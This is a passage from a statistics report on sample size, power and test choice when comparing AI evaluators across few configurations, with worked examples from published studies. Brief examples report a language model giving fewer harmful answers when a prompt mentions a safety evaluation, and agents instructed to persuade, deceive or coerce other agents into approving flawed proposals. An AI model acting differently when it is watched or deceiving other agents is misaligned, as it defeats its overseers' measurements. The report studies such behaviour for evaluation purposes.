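Miller's formula for the smallest detectable difference uses normal quantiles, so it omits this penalty. For eight configurations, it gives (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.4, or 6.7 points, but the correct figure is 7.8. It gives 15 as the number of configurations needed to detect a 5-point advantage, but the t-test needs 17. The gap is negligible at the sample sizes Miller had in mind, such as the 969 independent questions his worked example needs to detect a 3-point difference between two models.

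With unlimited responses from the same eight configurations, the smallest detectable difference would still be 6.9 points. Spreading the existing 1,600 labels over 16 configurations with 100 responses each would lower it to 5.6 points, even though each configuration-level difference would be noisier.

With the noise and spread of the running example, detecting a 2.8-point difference, like the one between JADES and StrongReject in Mu's comparison, would take nearly 50 configurations.

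*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar shortage with tasks as the unit. Thirteen AI agents predicted how laboratory experiments would rank on a measured outcome. On 100 public tasks, 17 of the 78 pairs of agents differed detectably after correction for the number of tests. On 16 private tasks, none did, and the smallest uncorrected p-value was 0.06. Refusals reduced the sample further, leaving some pairs with only one private task in common.

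### When the spread is unknown

All of this depends on τ. The table below keeps 200 responses per configuration and changes only τ.

| τ (points) | Smallest detectable difference, 8 configurations | The same with unlimited responses | Configurations needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 37 |

A researcher who guesses that τ is 3 when it is actually 10 will plan for about a quarter of the configurations the study needs. The guess also affects whether the researcher chooses to add configurations or collect more responses. More responses would help a good deal at τ = 3, where the noise accounts for about half of the variance of d, but hardly at all at τ = 10.

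With only eight rows of data, a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 3 points to more than 13, so someone using these data to plan a follow-up study could justify any number of configurations from 9 to about 60.

Using an intraclass correlation from a different kind of evaluation is risky. Qiu estimated 0.74 for templates in GSM-Symbolic and about 0.04 for code repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Part of that gap is because each GSM-Symbolic score averages 16 attempts, which removes much of the noise within a template. On SWE-bench, the correlation also varied between the systems tested, with the middle 90% ranging from 0.007 to 0.073.

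Earlier results on the same benchmark are a much better guide. Qiu used the published results of 10 randomly chosen SWE-bench systems to predict how much the standard deviation would change for 119 others if an evaluation concentrated its 40 tasks on fewer repositories. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% for the median system, and using three systems instead of ten was nearly as accurate. The prediction was less accurate for individual systems. With two repositories, the predicted standard deviation was 1.27 times the value for random tasks, and the middle half of systems had actual values between 1.13 and 1.37 times.

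Evaluator comparisons could work the same way if authors published each evaluator's accuracy in every configuration. A later team could then compute the spread for pairs of similar evaluators and use it to plan. Most papers report pooled accuracies, which cannot be used for this. A team can also estimate τ from its own data without learning which evaluator is ahead. Before any data exist, it is probably sensible to calculate G for a low, a middle and a high value of τ, and to check whether the study is still worth running at the high one.

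### Dividing a budget between configurations and responses

A researcher could detect an advantage of 3.8 points by spreading the same 1,600 labels over 64 independent configurations, 25 to each. Spreading labels this thinly would make sense if they were the only expense, but each configuration also has a cost of its own.

Suppose each configuration costs C before it yields anything, and each labelled response costs c. A study with G configurations then costs G(C + cm). For a fixed budget, the variance of the mean difference is proportional to

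(τ² + σ²/m)(C + cm) = τ²C + σ²c + τ²cm + σ²C/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. The first of them grows as m increases and the second shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving for m gives

m = √((C/c) × (σ²/τ²)).

This formula does not include the budget, so a team with more money should add configurations and keep the number of responses in each the same.

If a configuration costs as much as 50 labels, the best m in the running example is √(50 × 2,000/36), or about 53. The original 8 × 200 design costs as much as 2,000 labels, or 8 × (200 + 50). The table compares it with other designs that cost the same or slightly less.

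| Configurations × responses | Labels | Standard error (points) | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 2.40 | 7.8 |
| 13 × 100 | 1,300 | 2.08 | 6.3 |
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 1.95 | 5.8 |
| 26 × 25 | 650 | 2.11 | 6.2 |

The third design uses 600 fewer labels than the first and detects a difference 2 points smaller. The designs on either side of it are nearly as good, so m does not have to be exact. The formula's m also depends on τ, and is about 105 responses for τ = 3 and about 32 for τ = 10, but a choice between 50 and 100 loses little precision under any of these values. When G comes out very small, a researcher can do better by setting m below the formula's value and adding a configuration or two, because the formula minimises the standard error but does not account for the larger critical value that the t-test requires with few units.

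The choice of m depends on which resources are counted in C and which in c. If an attack method takes 20 minutes of computing per test case, that time counts toward c and is a reason to use a smaller m. Weeks spent negotiating access to a proprietary model count toward C, which is a reason to use a larger one.

The budget can also go toward having several people judge each response. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off by simulation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted statistical models to sets of human ratings, such as the toxicity scores that five raters gave each online comment. They used these models to simulate human ratings and the outputs of two systems. One system matched the human ratings in distribution and the other was a distorted copy, so a good experiment should tell them apart. They then held the total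 number of ratings fixed and varied the number per item.

The best split between items and raters depended on the measure. When the comparison used the average distance between a system's scores and the human scores, more raters per item gave stronger evidence, in some cases up to 100 raters. With 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference between the systems took at least 25 raters per item, far more than most datasets have. When the comparison counted the items on which one system came closer to the human scores than the other, more items were better. Extra raters add little to this count because small changes in an item's average rating often don't change which system is closer.

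Counting the responses on which only A or only B is right resembles the second measure, which suggests collecting more responses before adding raters. A rough calculation with the running example agrees. Suppose 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random. An error on a response where A and B disagree hands the point to the wrong evaluator, so A's true 5-point advantage appears as 4.5 points, and τ shrinks in the same proportion. The expected difference is then 2.0 standard errors. The researcher could triple the number of labels in one of three ways:

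- taking the majority of three labels for each response raises the figure to 2.1;
- labelling 600 responses in each configuration raises it to 2.2;
- running 24 configurations raises it to 3.5.

This assumes that labellers err independently. If they share a misunderstanding of the instructions, majority voting won't correct it. Even when they err independently, adding labellers is an expensive way to gain power. Homan and colleagues' simulations also treat items as independent, so they include no equivalent of τ.

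### Power for the design actually run

A power figure is design-matched when it describes the study as it was carried out, with the same configurations, responses per configuration, pairing, test and corrections. The formulas above cover simple designs. For anything more complicated, a researcher can simulate:

1. Draw G true differences from a distribution with the assumed mean and spread.
2. For each, generate m responses at the assumed rate of disagreement.
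3. Run the planned test, with any correction, on the simulated data.
4. Repeat several thousand times and count how often the test reports a difference.

For the running example with a true advantage of 5 points, about 44% of the simulated studies should report a difference. If the simulation gave every configuration the same true difference (τ = 0), its estimate of power would be far too high. Under that assumption, a study with eight configurations of 200 responses each could detect a difference of 3.7 points.

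The opposite mistake is also possible. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents make different decisions about people depending on their names. They wrote fictional profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, with six versions of each that differed only in a name suggesting race and gender. The six versions form a matched set, which is the unit of analysis. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they submitted every version two or three times and averaged the scores.

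The study's first power simulation used one call per version, although the study itself had two or three. Averaging over repeated calls reduces the noise, so the simulation understated the study's power by roughly a factor of two. In the corrected figures below, the shift is the change in one group's score, measured in standard deviations of the call-to-call noise.

| Matched sets | Calls per version | Power for a shift of 0.8 | Power for a shift of 0.5 |
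|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| About 50 | 2 | not given | 97% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 36 | 3 | not given | 97% |

Before the correction, a draft said that effects appeared in hiring because its 24 matched sets were about the number needed for power to reach the conventional level. With the right number of calls, power passes that level well before 24 sets, so the team withdrew the explanation. The correction also made the absence of an effect in lending and triage more informative, since a test with 12 sets and three calls would detect a large shift nine times in ten.

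The corrected figure of 92% power for a large shift does not apply to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the study's two lending models. That model had only two calls per version, so its power would be 77%. The simulated power depends only on the numbers of sets, groups and calls and on the size of the shift, so it apparently leaves out the team's correction for multiple testing across 34 tests.

The simulation also assumes that a name has the same effect in every profile (τ = 0). If some profiles leave more room for bias than others, additional calls would raise power by less than the table shows, and additional profiles would matter more. Morla and colleagues estimate this kind of variation in a separate analysis.

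Power also differs between estimates within the same study. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one AI agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another into approving a flawed proposal. They paired six influencing models with three target models in several environments, such as code review, and compared approval rates with and without an instruction to use influence. Before the main study, they simulated their planned analysis using variances from a pilot run, which they increased by half because the pilot covered only one environment. The table lists the smallest effects, in percentage points of approval, that they could detect with 80% power.

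| Estimate | 40 runs per condition | 100 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of models, one scenario | none below 40 | 24–25 |
| One pair of models, three scenarios | 22 | 13–14 |
| All 18 pairs in one environment | 5–10 | 4–7 |
| All 18 pairs in three environments | 3 | 2 |

(The runs are for each pair of models in each scenario. The smaller number applies to an analysis that keeps only the runs in which the agent followed its instructions.)

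The top row is so poor partly because an estimate for one pair and one scenario rests on 80 runs in total, while the bottom row pools 8,640. The other reason is that the team planned 216 tests of single pairs, and its correction for that many requires a p-value below about 0.0002. When there are few units, the correction alone can considerably raise the smallest detectable difference. In the running example, comparing five evaluators in all 10 pairs with the same kind of correction would raise it from 7.8 points to about 12.

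Pooling gives the study ample power to detect an average effect across the models and scenarios it used. But a non-significant result for one pair is only weak evidence of no effect, because the test could easily miss a difference of 20 points. Smith and colleagues therefore base their conclusions from the 40-run analysis on the pooled estimates.

The pooled figures still describe only the models tested. The effect of persuasion in code review ranged from a fall of about 3 points for one pair of models to a rise of 64 for another, and noise is unlikely to account for most of that range. A standard error for new models would have to include this variation, but the pooled analysis leaves it out. For a claim about new target models, the sample size is three, no matter how many thousands of runs are pooled. With a sample of three, a t-test can reliably detect an average effect only if it is more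 than three times the standard deviation between models.

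## Choosing a test that works with few configurations

The detectable differences calculated so far are those of a paired t-test. Other tests can use the same eight configuration-level differences, and in the running example they disagree about A's 5-point lead:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Clustered standard error with the normal distribution | p = 0.026 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 95% interval from 0.6 to 9.4 points, which excludes 0 |
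| Paired t-test | p = 0.076 |
| Sign-flip test | p = 0.102 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | p = 0.102 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | p = 0.117 |
| Sign test | p = 0.289 |

A researcher who tried every row could pick either of the top two and claim that one evaluator is better, so the researcher has to choose the test before seeing the results. The choice should depend on what each test assumes and how it behaves when G is small.

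None of these tests can correct for a wrong unit of analysis. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) surveyed simulated shoppers, which were language models given short demographic profiles. To create a comparison with no true difference, they split 50 wordings of one message about buying sneakers in half and tested whether the shoppers preferred either half. With the shopper as the unit, the sign test and the Wilcoxon test gave false positives in more than 80% of trials in the worst settings. All the shoppers read the same wordings, so one awkward wording could affect many of their responses at once. Running any test in the table on eight cells that share models or attack methods would be the same mistake.

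### The paired t-test

The t-test divides the mean difference between the evaluators by its standard error and compares the result with the t distribution. It requires the differences to be independent across configurations and their mean to be roughly normal. Averaging over 200 responses makes the noise in each difference close to normal, but the true differences can follow any distribution across configurations, and eight values are too few to show its shape.

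If that shape is symmetrical with a few extreme values, or if some configurations are noisier than others, the t-test is generally conservative. A lopsided shape is more of a problem. Suppose A leads by 2 points in nine configurations out of ten and trails by 18 points in the tenth, perhaps because it misreads responses in one language. A's average advantage is 0, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the same spread as in the running example. A random sample of eight configurations has a 43% chance of including none where A trails. Given enough responses per configuration, all eight differences would then be close to +2, and every method in the table would lead to the conclusion that A is better. A different test would not help, because the sample contains none of the configurations in which A does badly.

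The t-test also requires a very large lead, relative to its standard error, when G is tiny. To be significant, the lead must be at least 4.3 standard errors with three configurations and 12.7 with two.

### The sign-flip test

The sign-flip test replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. Its null hypothesis is that each configuration-level difference was as likely to come out with the opposite sign, so that A's 12-point lead in configuration 2 could equally have been a 12-point lead for B. The test has four steps:

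1. Calculate the G differences and their mean.
2. Write down the sizes of the differences without their signs, and list every way of putting a plus or a minus in front of each. There are 2^G such arrangements.
3. Calculate the mean for every arrangement.
4. Report the share of arrangements whose mean is at least as far from 0 as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

With eight configurations there are 256 arrangements, few enough to work through by hand. The sizes in the running example are 5, 12, 2, 9, 15, 2, 5 and 4, which add up to 54. Making a difference negative lowers the total by twice its size. The observed total is 40, because a 2 and a 5 are negative and 54 − 2 × 7 = 40. An arrangement therefore favours A at least as strongly as the data do if its negative sizes add up to 7 or less. Those arrangements are easy to count:

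- 1 has no negative sizes.
- 5 have one negative size, which is a 2, the other 2, the 4, a 5 or the other 5.
- 7 have two negative sizes: both 2s (1 way), a 2 and the 4 (2 ways), or a 2 and a 5 (4 ways).
- None has three or more, because even the smallest three add up to 8.

That makes 13 arrangements. Reversing all the signs in each one gives 13 more that favour B just as strongly, so the p-value is 26/256, or 0.102. With many more configurations, the full list gets too long, and a researcher can instead draw a few thousand arrangements at random.

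The test doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, but it does require them to be symmetric around 0 under the null hypothesis. They would be symmetric if A and B were interchangeable. Symmetry fails in the lopsided example, where the average advantage is 0 but A never leads by 18 points. It also fails if someone tuned A's instructions on these same responses, because A then has an advantage here that it won't have elsewhere. The test stays valid if researchers have already looked at the sizes of the differences, as long as they haven't seen the signs.

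*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a sign-flip test to compare AI agents on 136 software-deployment tasks. Many of the tasks are variants of one another, so the paper groups them into 14 families and treats each family as one unit. Gemini-3.6-Flash completed 75.0% of tasks and Claude-Sonnet-5 completed 72.8%, a gap of three tasks with a p-value of 0.59. Gemini-3.6-Flash's lead over the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had a p-value of 0.0015. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the test accounts for variation between families but does not separately estimate how much an agent's score would change on a second run.

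### Tests that use only ranks or signs

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a sign-flip test on ranks. A researcher ranks the differences by absolute size from 1 (smallest) to G, giving ties the average of their ranks. In the running example, B's two wins are among the smaller differences, with ranks of 1.5 and 4.5 that sum to 6 out of a total of 36. Of the 256 possible sign assignments, 30 give a split at least this uneven, so p = 0.117.

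Ranks limit the influence of one extreme configuration, since a lead of 15 points counts the same as a lead of 50 if it is the largest. This helps if the extreme value comes from a data fault but hurts if the size of the lead matters. The test assumes the same symmetry as the sign-flip test. Software often replaces the exact count with a normal approximation, which can make the p-value too small when G is small. If A wins in all five configurations, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.043, but the exact value is 0.0625.

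The sign test ignores the sizes of the differences. It counts how many configurations A won and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. A won six of eight, and 74 of the 256 possible sequences of coin tosses are at least as uneven, so p = 0.289. The test assumes only that the configurations are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, A is as likely to win one as to lose it, but it has much less power than the t-test when the differences are normal. If they are, and A's true average advantage is 5 points, A wins about 77% of configurations, and the sign test has about 12% power with eight of them, compared with 44% for the t-test. The sign-flip test should come close to the t-test because it also uses the sizes.

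The sign test also checks whether one evaluator wins more often than the other, which is slightly different from whether its average advantage differs from 0. In the lopsided example, A wins nine configurations in ten, and the sign test would be right to detect that even though A's average advantage is 0.

### The smallest p-value a test can return

The resolution of a test is the smallest p-value it can return with the number of units at hand. For the two-sided sign-flip test, the best possible result for A is a lead in every configuration. Only one of the 2^G arrangements matches it, and one more, with every sign reversed, is equally extreme in B's favour. The resolution is therefore

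2/2^G.

The smallest two-sided p-value the test can produce is 0.0625 for five configurations, 0.031 for six and 0.0078 for eight. With five, no result can reach the 5% level, however large A's lead is and however many responses the researcher collects. The Wilcoxon test and the sign test have the same limit. The t-test doesn't, because it extrapolates from an assumed normal distribution.

This limit affected Helm and Priebe's test, which flips the sign of one difference per wording. They found the test somewhat conservative with five wordings because its p-values were so coarse. With five wordings, the exact p-value never falls below 0.0625, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. Their proof that power approaches 100% as the number of simulated shoppers grows, for any fixed number of wordings, therefore cannot be right in this case. They found much higher power with 20 wordings than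 with 5 for nearly every model, even though they asked each question fewer times to keep the total the same. At least part of that gain must come from the finer p-values that 20 wordings allow.

Ties make the resolution worse. A difference of 0 is still 0 after a sign flip, so only the non-zero differences count towards G. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether language models respond differently when a prompt mentions a safety evaluation. They used 20 requests, each in several versions. One model, OLMo-3-Instruct, gave harmful answers 3.6 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned an evaluation than when it mentioned a live user, and a Wilcoxon test across the 20 requests gave p = 0.024. But 14 of the requests showed no difference, and the other six all differed in the same direction. The smallest p-value an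 exact test can give with six differences is 0.031, so the reported value presumably comes from a normal approximation. The exact p-value is still below 0.05, but it is based on only six requests.

### Resolution and power

A test with fine resolution can still have low power, because resolution depends only on the number of units, while power also depends on the size of the true difference. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) candidly describes confusing the two.

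Kwon compared four versions of an AI code-review pipeline on eight cases with planted defects, running each version three times on every case. A version that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of its 24 runs, and a version that reviewed it once found it in 14. Fisher's exact test, which treats each version's 24 runs as independent, gave a p-value of 0.017. But the runs were far from independent, since all three had the same outcome in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and version. The version that reviewed twice did better in five cases and tied in the other three. A sign-flip test with the case as the unit gave a p-value of 0.0625, the smallest possible with only five untied cases.

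The p-value also rose in a comparison with an external tool, from 0.019 with Fisher's test to 0.109 with the sign-flip test. The pipeline found the defect in 18 runs and the tool in 9, and the pipeline won seven cases and lost one. The sign test gave a slightly lower p-value of 0.070 because it ignores the size of the one loss, which was fairly large.

Kwon's draft treated 2/256 = 0.0078 as a measure of power and said that five wins to none would be significant. A review caught both errors. The figure 0.0078 is the test's resolution, the smallest p-value it can produce, and doesn't depend on the size of the true difference. Five wins to none gives p = 0.0625.

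With eight configurations and no ties, the sign test uses little of the permitted 5% risk of false positives. Seven wins to one gives p = 0.070, so only eight to none is significant, and a result that extreme occurs 0.8% of the time if neither version is better. Leaving so much of the risk unused greatly reduces power, by an amount that varies irregularly with the number of configurations, G. The table shows the power of the sign test when A wins each configuration with probability 0.9.

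| G | Smallest p-value | Wins needed for significance | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 | 3.1% | 53% |
| 7 | 0.016 | 7 | 1.6% | 48% |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 8 | 0.8% | 43% |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 8 | 3.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 9 | 2.1% | 74% |
| 11 | 0.0010 | 10 | 1.2% | 70% |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 10 | 3.9% | 89% |

Going from six configurations to eight improves the resolution fourfold but lowers the power from 53% to 43%, because A now has to win all eight. A ninth configuration raises the power to 77%, because A can then lose once and still pass the test. For the sign test, 9 or 12 configurations are therefore better than 8 or 11. The sign-flip test is much less erratic, because differences of varying size produce many more possible p-values. With eight configurations and no ties, its false positive rate can reach 4.7%, close to the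 permitted 5%.

Kwon's power figures are more optimistic than the table's because they assume that every case the better version fails to win is a tie. On that assumption, Kwon estimated that eight cases give 80% power if the better version has an 80% chance of winning each one. If the cases it failed to win were losses, the power would be 17%, and reaching 80% would take 20 cases instead of the 9 that Kwon calculated. Kwon calls the assumption the most favourable one, and the recommendation to add cases rather than repeated runs holds either way.

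Kwon also names two ways the sign-flip test's assumption could fail. The versions ran at different times, and the analysis kept only the last successful run of each. If either fact favoured one version, the differences between them would not be symmetrical around 0 even if both were equally good. Evaluators that judge stored responses avoid most of this problem, although an LLM judge accessed through a commercial interface can change within days.

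### Comparing several evaluators

A study with six evaluators has 15 pairs to compare. If all six are equally good and each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the study is likely to find at least one false winner. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The smallest p-value the sign-flip test can produce with nine configurations is 0.0039, so the study needs at least ten configurations before any pair can pass, even if one evaluator beats another in every configuration.

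| Evaluators | Pairs | p-value needed | Fewest configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.017 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0033 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 11 |

These minimums assume a perfect record, so they don't measure the realistic chance of success. Holm's correction, a less severe variant of Bonferroni, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni, but the smallest p-value faces the same threshold, so the minimum number of configurations stays the same. In Kwon's study, Holm's correction for four comparisons raised the smallest sign-flip p-value from 0.0625 to 0.25.

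A larger G allows smaller p-values. With the 14 task families in *FDE-Bench*, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and the p-value of 0.0015 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 pairs of the benchmark's seven models.

With eight configurations, the t-test can pass a strict threshold that the sign-flip test cannot, if the lead is about 4.4 standard errors instead of the usual 2.4. But this result relies on the far tail of the t distribution, and so on an assumption about rare values that eight differences are too few to check. A significant t-test therefore deserves some suspicion when its p-value is smaller than the sign-flip test can produce.

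*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists the Bonferroni correction among common practices that fit AI evaluations poorly. The comparisons share the same items, so they are strongly dependent, and the correction is stricter than necessary. With six evaluators, the differences between one evaluator and each of the other five determine all 15 pairwise differences.

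A joint sign-flip test takes this dependence into account. For each arrangement of signs, the researcher applies the same signs to all 15 pairs and records the largest lead among them. A pair's p-value is the share of arrangements in which this largest lead is at least as big as the pair's observed lead. The test still controls the risk of declaring any false winner, and its smallest possible p-value is still 2/2^G, so six configurations can be enough for the pair with the largest lead. It is simpler to test fewer pairs. A team that has developed a new evaluator may only want to know whether it beats each of five existing ones. That takes five comparisons, each with a threshold of 0.01, which eight configurations can meet.

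### Two kinds of bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing configurations. A researcher draws eight configurations at random from the original eight, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the mean difference for that sample, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these means forms the interval, which runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points in the running example.

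The method assumes that the configurations in the sample resemble the population closely enough to stand in for it, and eight rarely do. The interval is also too narrow, for the same reasons as a clustered standard error combined with the normal distribution. When the differences are normal and the configurations have equal numbers of responses, the false-positive rate of that calculation follows directly from the t distribution:

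| G | False-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | 11% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 6% |

The bootstrap interval has approximately the same rates, which is consistent with the poor coverage that Qiu found when resampling 10 templates. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, based on simulations of AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would report none for the eight differences in the running example. Arawjo describes that cutoff as only loosely informed by the simulations. It seems too strict for exact tests, whose false-positive rate stays at or below 5% with any number of units if their assumptions hold, but it is a reasonable warning that these tests can have low power with so few units.

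The studentized bootstrap, a common refinement, divides each resampled estimate by its own standard error. In principle, this corrects for uncertainty in the spread, but it can become unstable when events are rare. Burnat and Davidson used it to check whether later training had changed OLMo-3's response to prompts that mention an evaluation. For harmful answers, a regression with clustered standard errors gave p = 0.025, and the studentized bootstrap over the same 20 requests gave p = 0.18.

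Harmful answers were rare in the trained model, and one request produced 29 of the 48. Some resamples therefore contained almost no harmful answers in one condition, which made their standard errors erratic. In 26 of 1,000 resamples, the statistical model could not be fitted. Burnat and Davidson attribute the higher p-value to this instability and keep 0.025 as their main result for harmful answers. They note that the estimate had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples.

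The p-value of 0.025 isn't trustworthy, even though their diagnosis is reasonable. A clustered standard error tends to be too small with only 20 clusters, and more so when one request accounts for over half of the events. The stable sign is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every resample draws on the same 20 requests. The safest reading is that these data cannot establish the effect on harmful answers at the 5% level. The choice of method mattered less for refusals, which were much more common, with the two methods giving p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

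The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in the data and randomises signs instead:

1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest set to 0, and keep the residuals (the part of each observation that the model fails to explain).
2. For each cluster, toss a coin and either keep all its residuals or reverse all their signs.
3. Add the residuals back to the fitted values. This creates an artificial dataset with no effect.
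4. Fit the full regression to it and divide the estimated effect by its clustered standard error.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The p-value is the share of these ratios at least as large as the one in the real data.

In a plain comparison of two evaluators with equal numbers of responses, the residuals in the first step are the differences themselves, so the wild bootstrap reduces to the sign-flip test. Both tests therefore have the same resolution, and both give a p-value of 0.102 in the running example. With eight clusters, running 10,000 bootstrap repetitions only redraws the same 256 arrangements.

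The wild bootstrap is more useful when the analysis has to adjust for other variables. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked eight language models which gender usually performs each of 22 occupational and domestic roles, then had them write scripts about people in those roles. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the models' scripts were 0.72 points more male than their answers. The regression used 37,707 responses but only 22 clusters, one per role. The p-value was 0.0002 with ordinary clustering and 0.0018 with the wild bootstrap.

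Nearly all of that increase comes from the small number of clusters. Comparing the original ratio of 3.69 with a t distribution for 22 clusters, instead of the normal distribution, is enough to raise the p-value to about 0.0014. The original and increased p-values are both far below 0.05, so the conclusion did not change. The conclusion was less secure when Kazemi and colleagues scored the direct answers on a coarser three-point scale to match the scripts. The shift shrank to 0.54 points, and the p-value rose from 0.044 with the clustered standard error to 0.053 with the wild bootstrap. They report both values and treat the coarser analysis as a lower bound on the effect.

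### Mixed and Bayesian models

A mixed model estimates the average advantage Δ, the between-configuration spread τ and the within-configuration noise together, usually from the individual responses. It can handle crossed designs and configurations of different sizes. It assumes the true differences are normally distributed, and it needs a usable estimate of τ, which is hard to get with few configurations.

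The estimate of τ can even be 0. In the running example, the eight differences have a variance of 46, and subtracting 10 for noise leaves 36, so τ is estimated as 6. If the true τ were 3 points, the observed variance would fall below the noise variance of 10 in about 18% of studies with eight configurations. The model would then set τ to 0 and treat the 1,600 responses as independent, which gives the same small standard error as the pooled analysis.

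Burnat and Davidson avoided a mixed model as their main analysis for a related reason. They judged that 20 requests were too few to estimate the variances well. They did fit a Bayesian mixed model as a check, and its 95% interval for the effect on harmful answers excluded 0 by a wide margin. That model gave each request its own overall rate of harmful answers but assumed that the wording had the same effect on every request. In this report's terms, it allowed configurations to differ in difficulty but set τ to 0. A model for comparing evaluators also needs a term for variation in the difference itself (a random slope), or it will leave out the uncertainty that a small G creates.

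A Bayesian model also requires a prior for each unknown quantity, which is a probability distribution for that quantity before the data come in. The model combines the priors with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that A is better. The prior on τ keeps the estimate of τ from falling to 0.

There is a good argument for using a prior on τ, because a researcher usually knows more about τ than the observed differences show. Eight differences are consistent with a τ anywhere from about 3 points to more than 13. But A and B disagree on 20% of responses, so neither the difference between them in any configuration nor τ can exceed 20 points. The t-test doesn't use this limit, so with only two or three configurations it has to allow for implausibly large spreads that a sensible prior would rule out.

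The counterargument is that with so few units, the prior on τ can determine the answer. The table shows how much the answer depends on the prior in the running example, using half-normal priors for τ (the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on 0) with three different scales. The calculations treat the noise variance as known and all values of Δ as equally plausible beforehand.

| Scale of the prior (points) | Range with 95% of the prior for τ | 95% interval for A's advantage | Probability that B is better |
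|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 3.9 | 1.4 to 8.6 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0 to 9.8 | 0.1 to 9.9 | 2% |
| 10 | 0 to 19.6 | −0.6 to 10.6 | 4% |

The data are the same in every row, but a researcher who expects evaluators' advantages to be fairly constant across configurations concludes that A is better, while one who allows for large variation does not. Scales of 5 and 10 both seem defensible for this example, yet only one of the two resulting intervals includes 0. The widest interval is nearly identical to the t-test's, which ran from −0.7 to 10.7.

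The counterargument applies mainly to borderline results. If A had led by 10 points with the same scatter, all three intervals would exclude 0, the widest running from 4.4 to 15.6. The counterargument is also much weaker when the scale of the prior comes from the measured spreads of similar pairs of evaluators, because a critic then has something specific to dispute. However, few papers report the figures needed to set the scale this way.

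Until they do, a sign-flip test is the better choice for the main claim, because the researcher has to choose only the unit and the statistic. A Bayesian model can accompany it if the researcher fixes the prior beforehand and repeats the analysis with a narrower and a wider prior. When the conclusion changes between reasonable priors, as it does here, the study needs more configurations.

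## Checking power without seeing which evaluator is ahead

The sign-flip test on the running example gave a p-value of 0.102. If the researcher adds configurations because 0.102 is close to 0.05, the false-positive rate is no longer 5%. Suppose A and B are equally accurate on average and the first eight configurations happen to give p = 0.102. Adding eight more and testing all 16 would then produce a significant result about 13% of the time.

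The risk grows with every further attempt. A researcher who tests after every eight configurations, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has a false-positive rate of about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Without a limit on the number of tests, a false positive is certain sooner or later. (These figures treat the mean difference as normally distributed.)

Deciding whether to add configurations without using the result avoids this problem. Outcome-blind power calibration means estimating or checking the power of a planned test from information that does not reveal which evaluator is ahead. The phrase has no settled definition and is best read strictly, because someone who does not know which evaluator leads may still know the size of the lead, which is enough to calculate a two-sided p-value.

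### What the researcher may look at

| Information | Safe to see? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of configurations and of responses in each | Yes | The design fixes both |
| Number of disagreements in each configuration | Yes | It is the same whichever evaluator was right |
| Absolute differences (5, 12, 2, 9, 15, 2, 5 and 4 points) | Yes | They are the same whichever evaluator leads |
| Data with the evaluators' names shuffled separately in each configuration | Yes | The shuffling makes every sign random |
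| Data with the names replaced by X and Y throughout | No | The size of the lead and the p-value do not change |
| Standard deviation of the signed differences | No | Together with the absolute differences, it gives the size of the lead |
| Signed differences, the two accuracies, p-values | No | They contain the result |

To blind the comparison, the names X and Y have to be shuffled separately in each configuration, so that X is A in some rows and B in others. If X were the same evaluator throughout, its lead would still be 5 points (or −5), and the sign-flip test would still return 0.102.

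Although the standard deviation of the signed differences has no sign, anyone who also knows the absolute differences can use it to work out the size of the mean difference and the t-test's p-value. In the running example, the squares of the absolute differences add up to 524. If the standard deviation is 6.8 points, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 7 × 46.3, or 324. The remaining 200 is 8 times the square of the mean, so the mean is 5 points in one direction or the other, which gives a p-value of 0.076.

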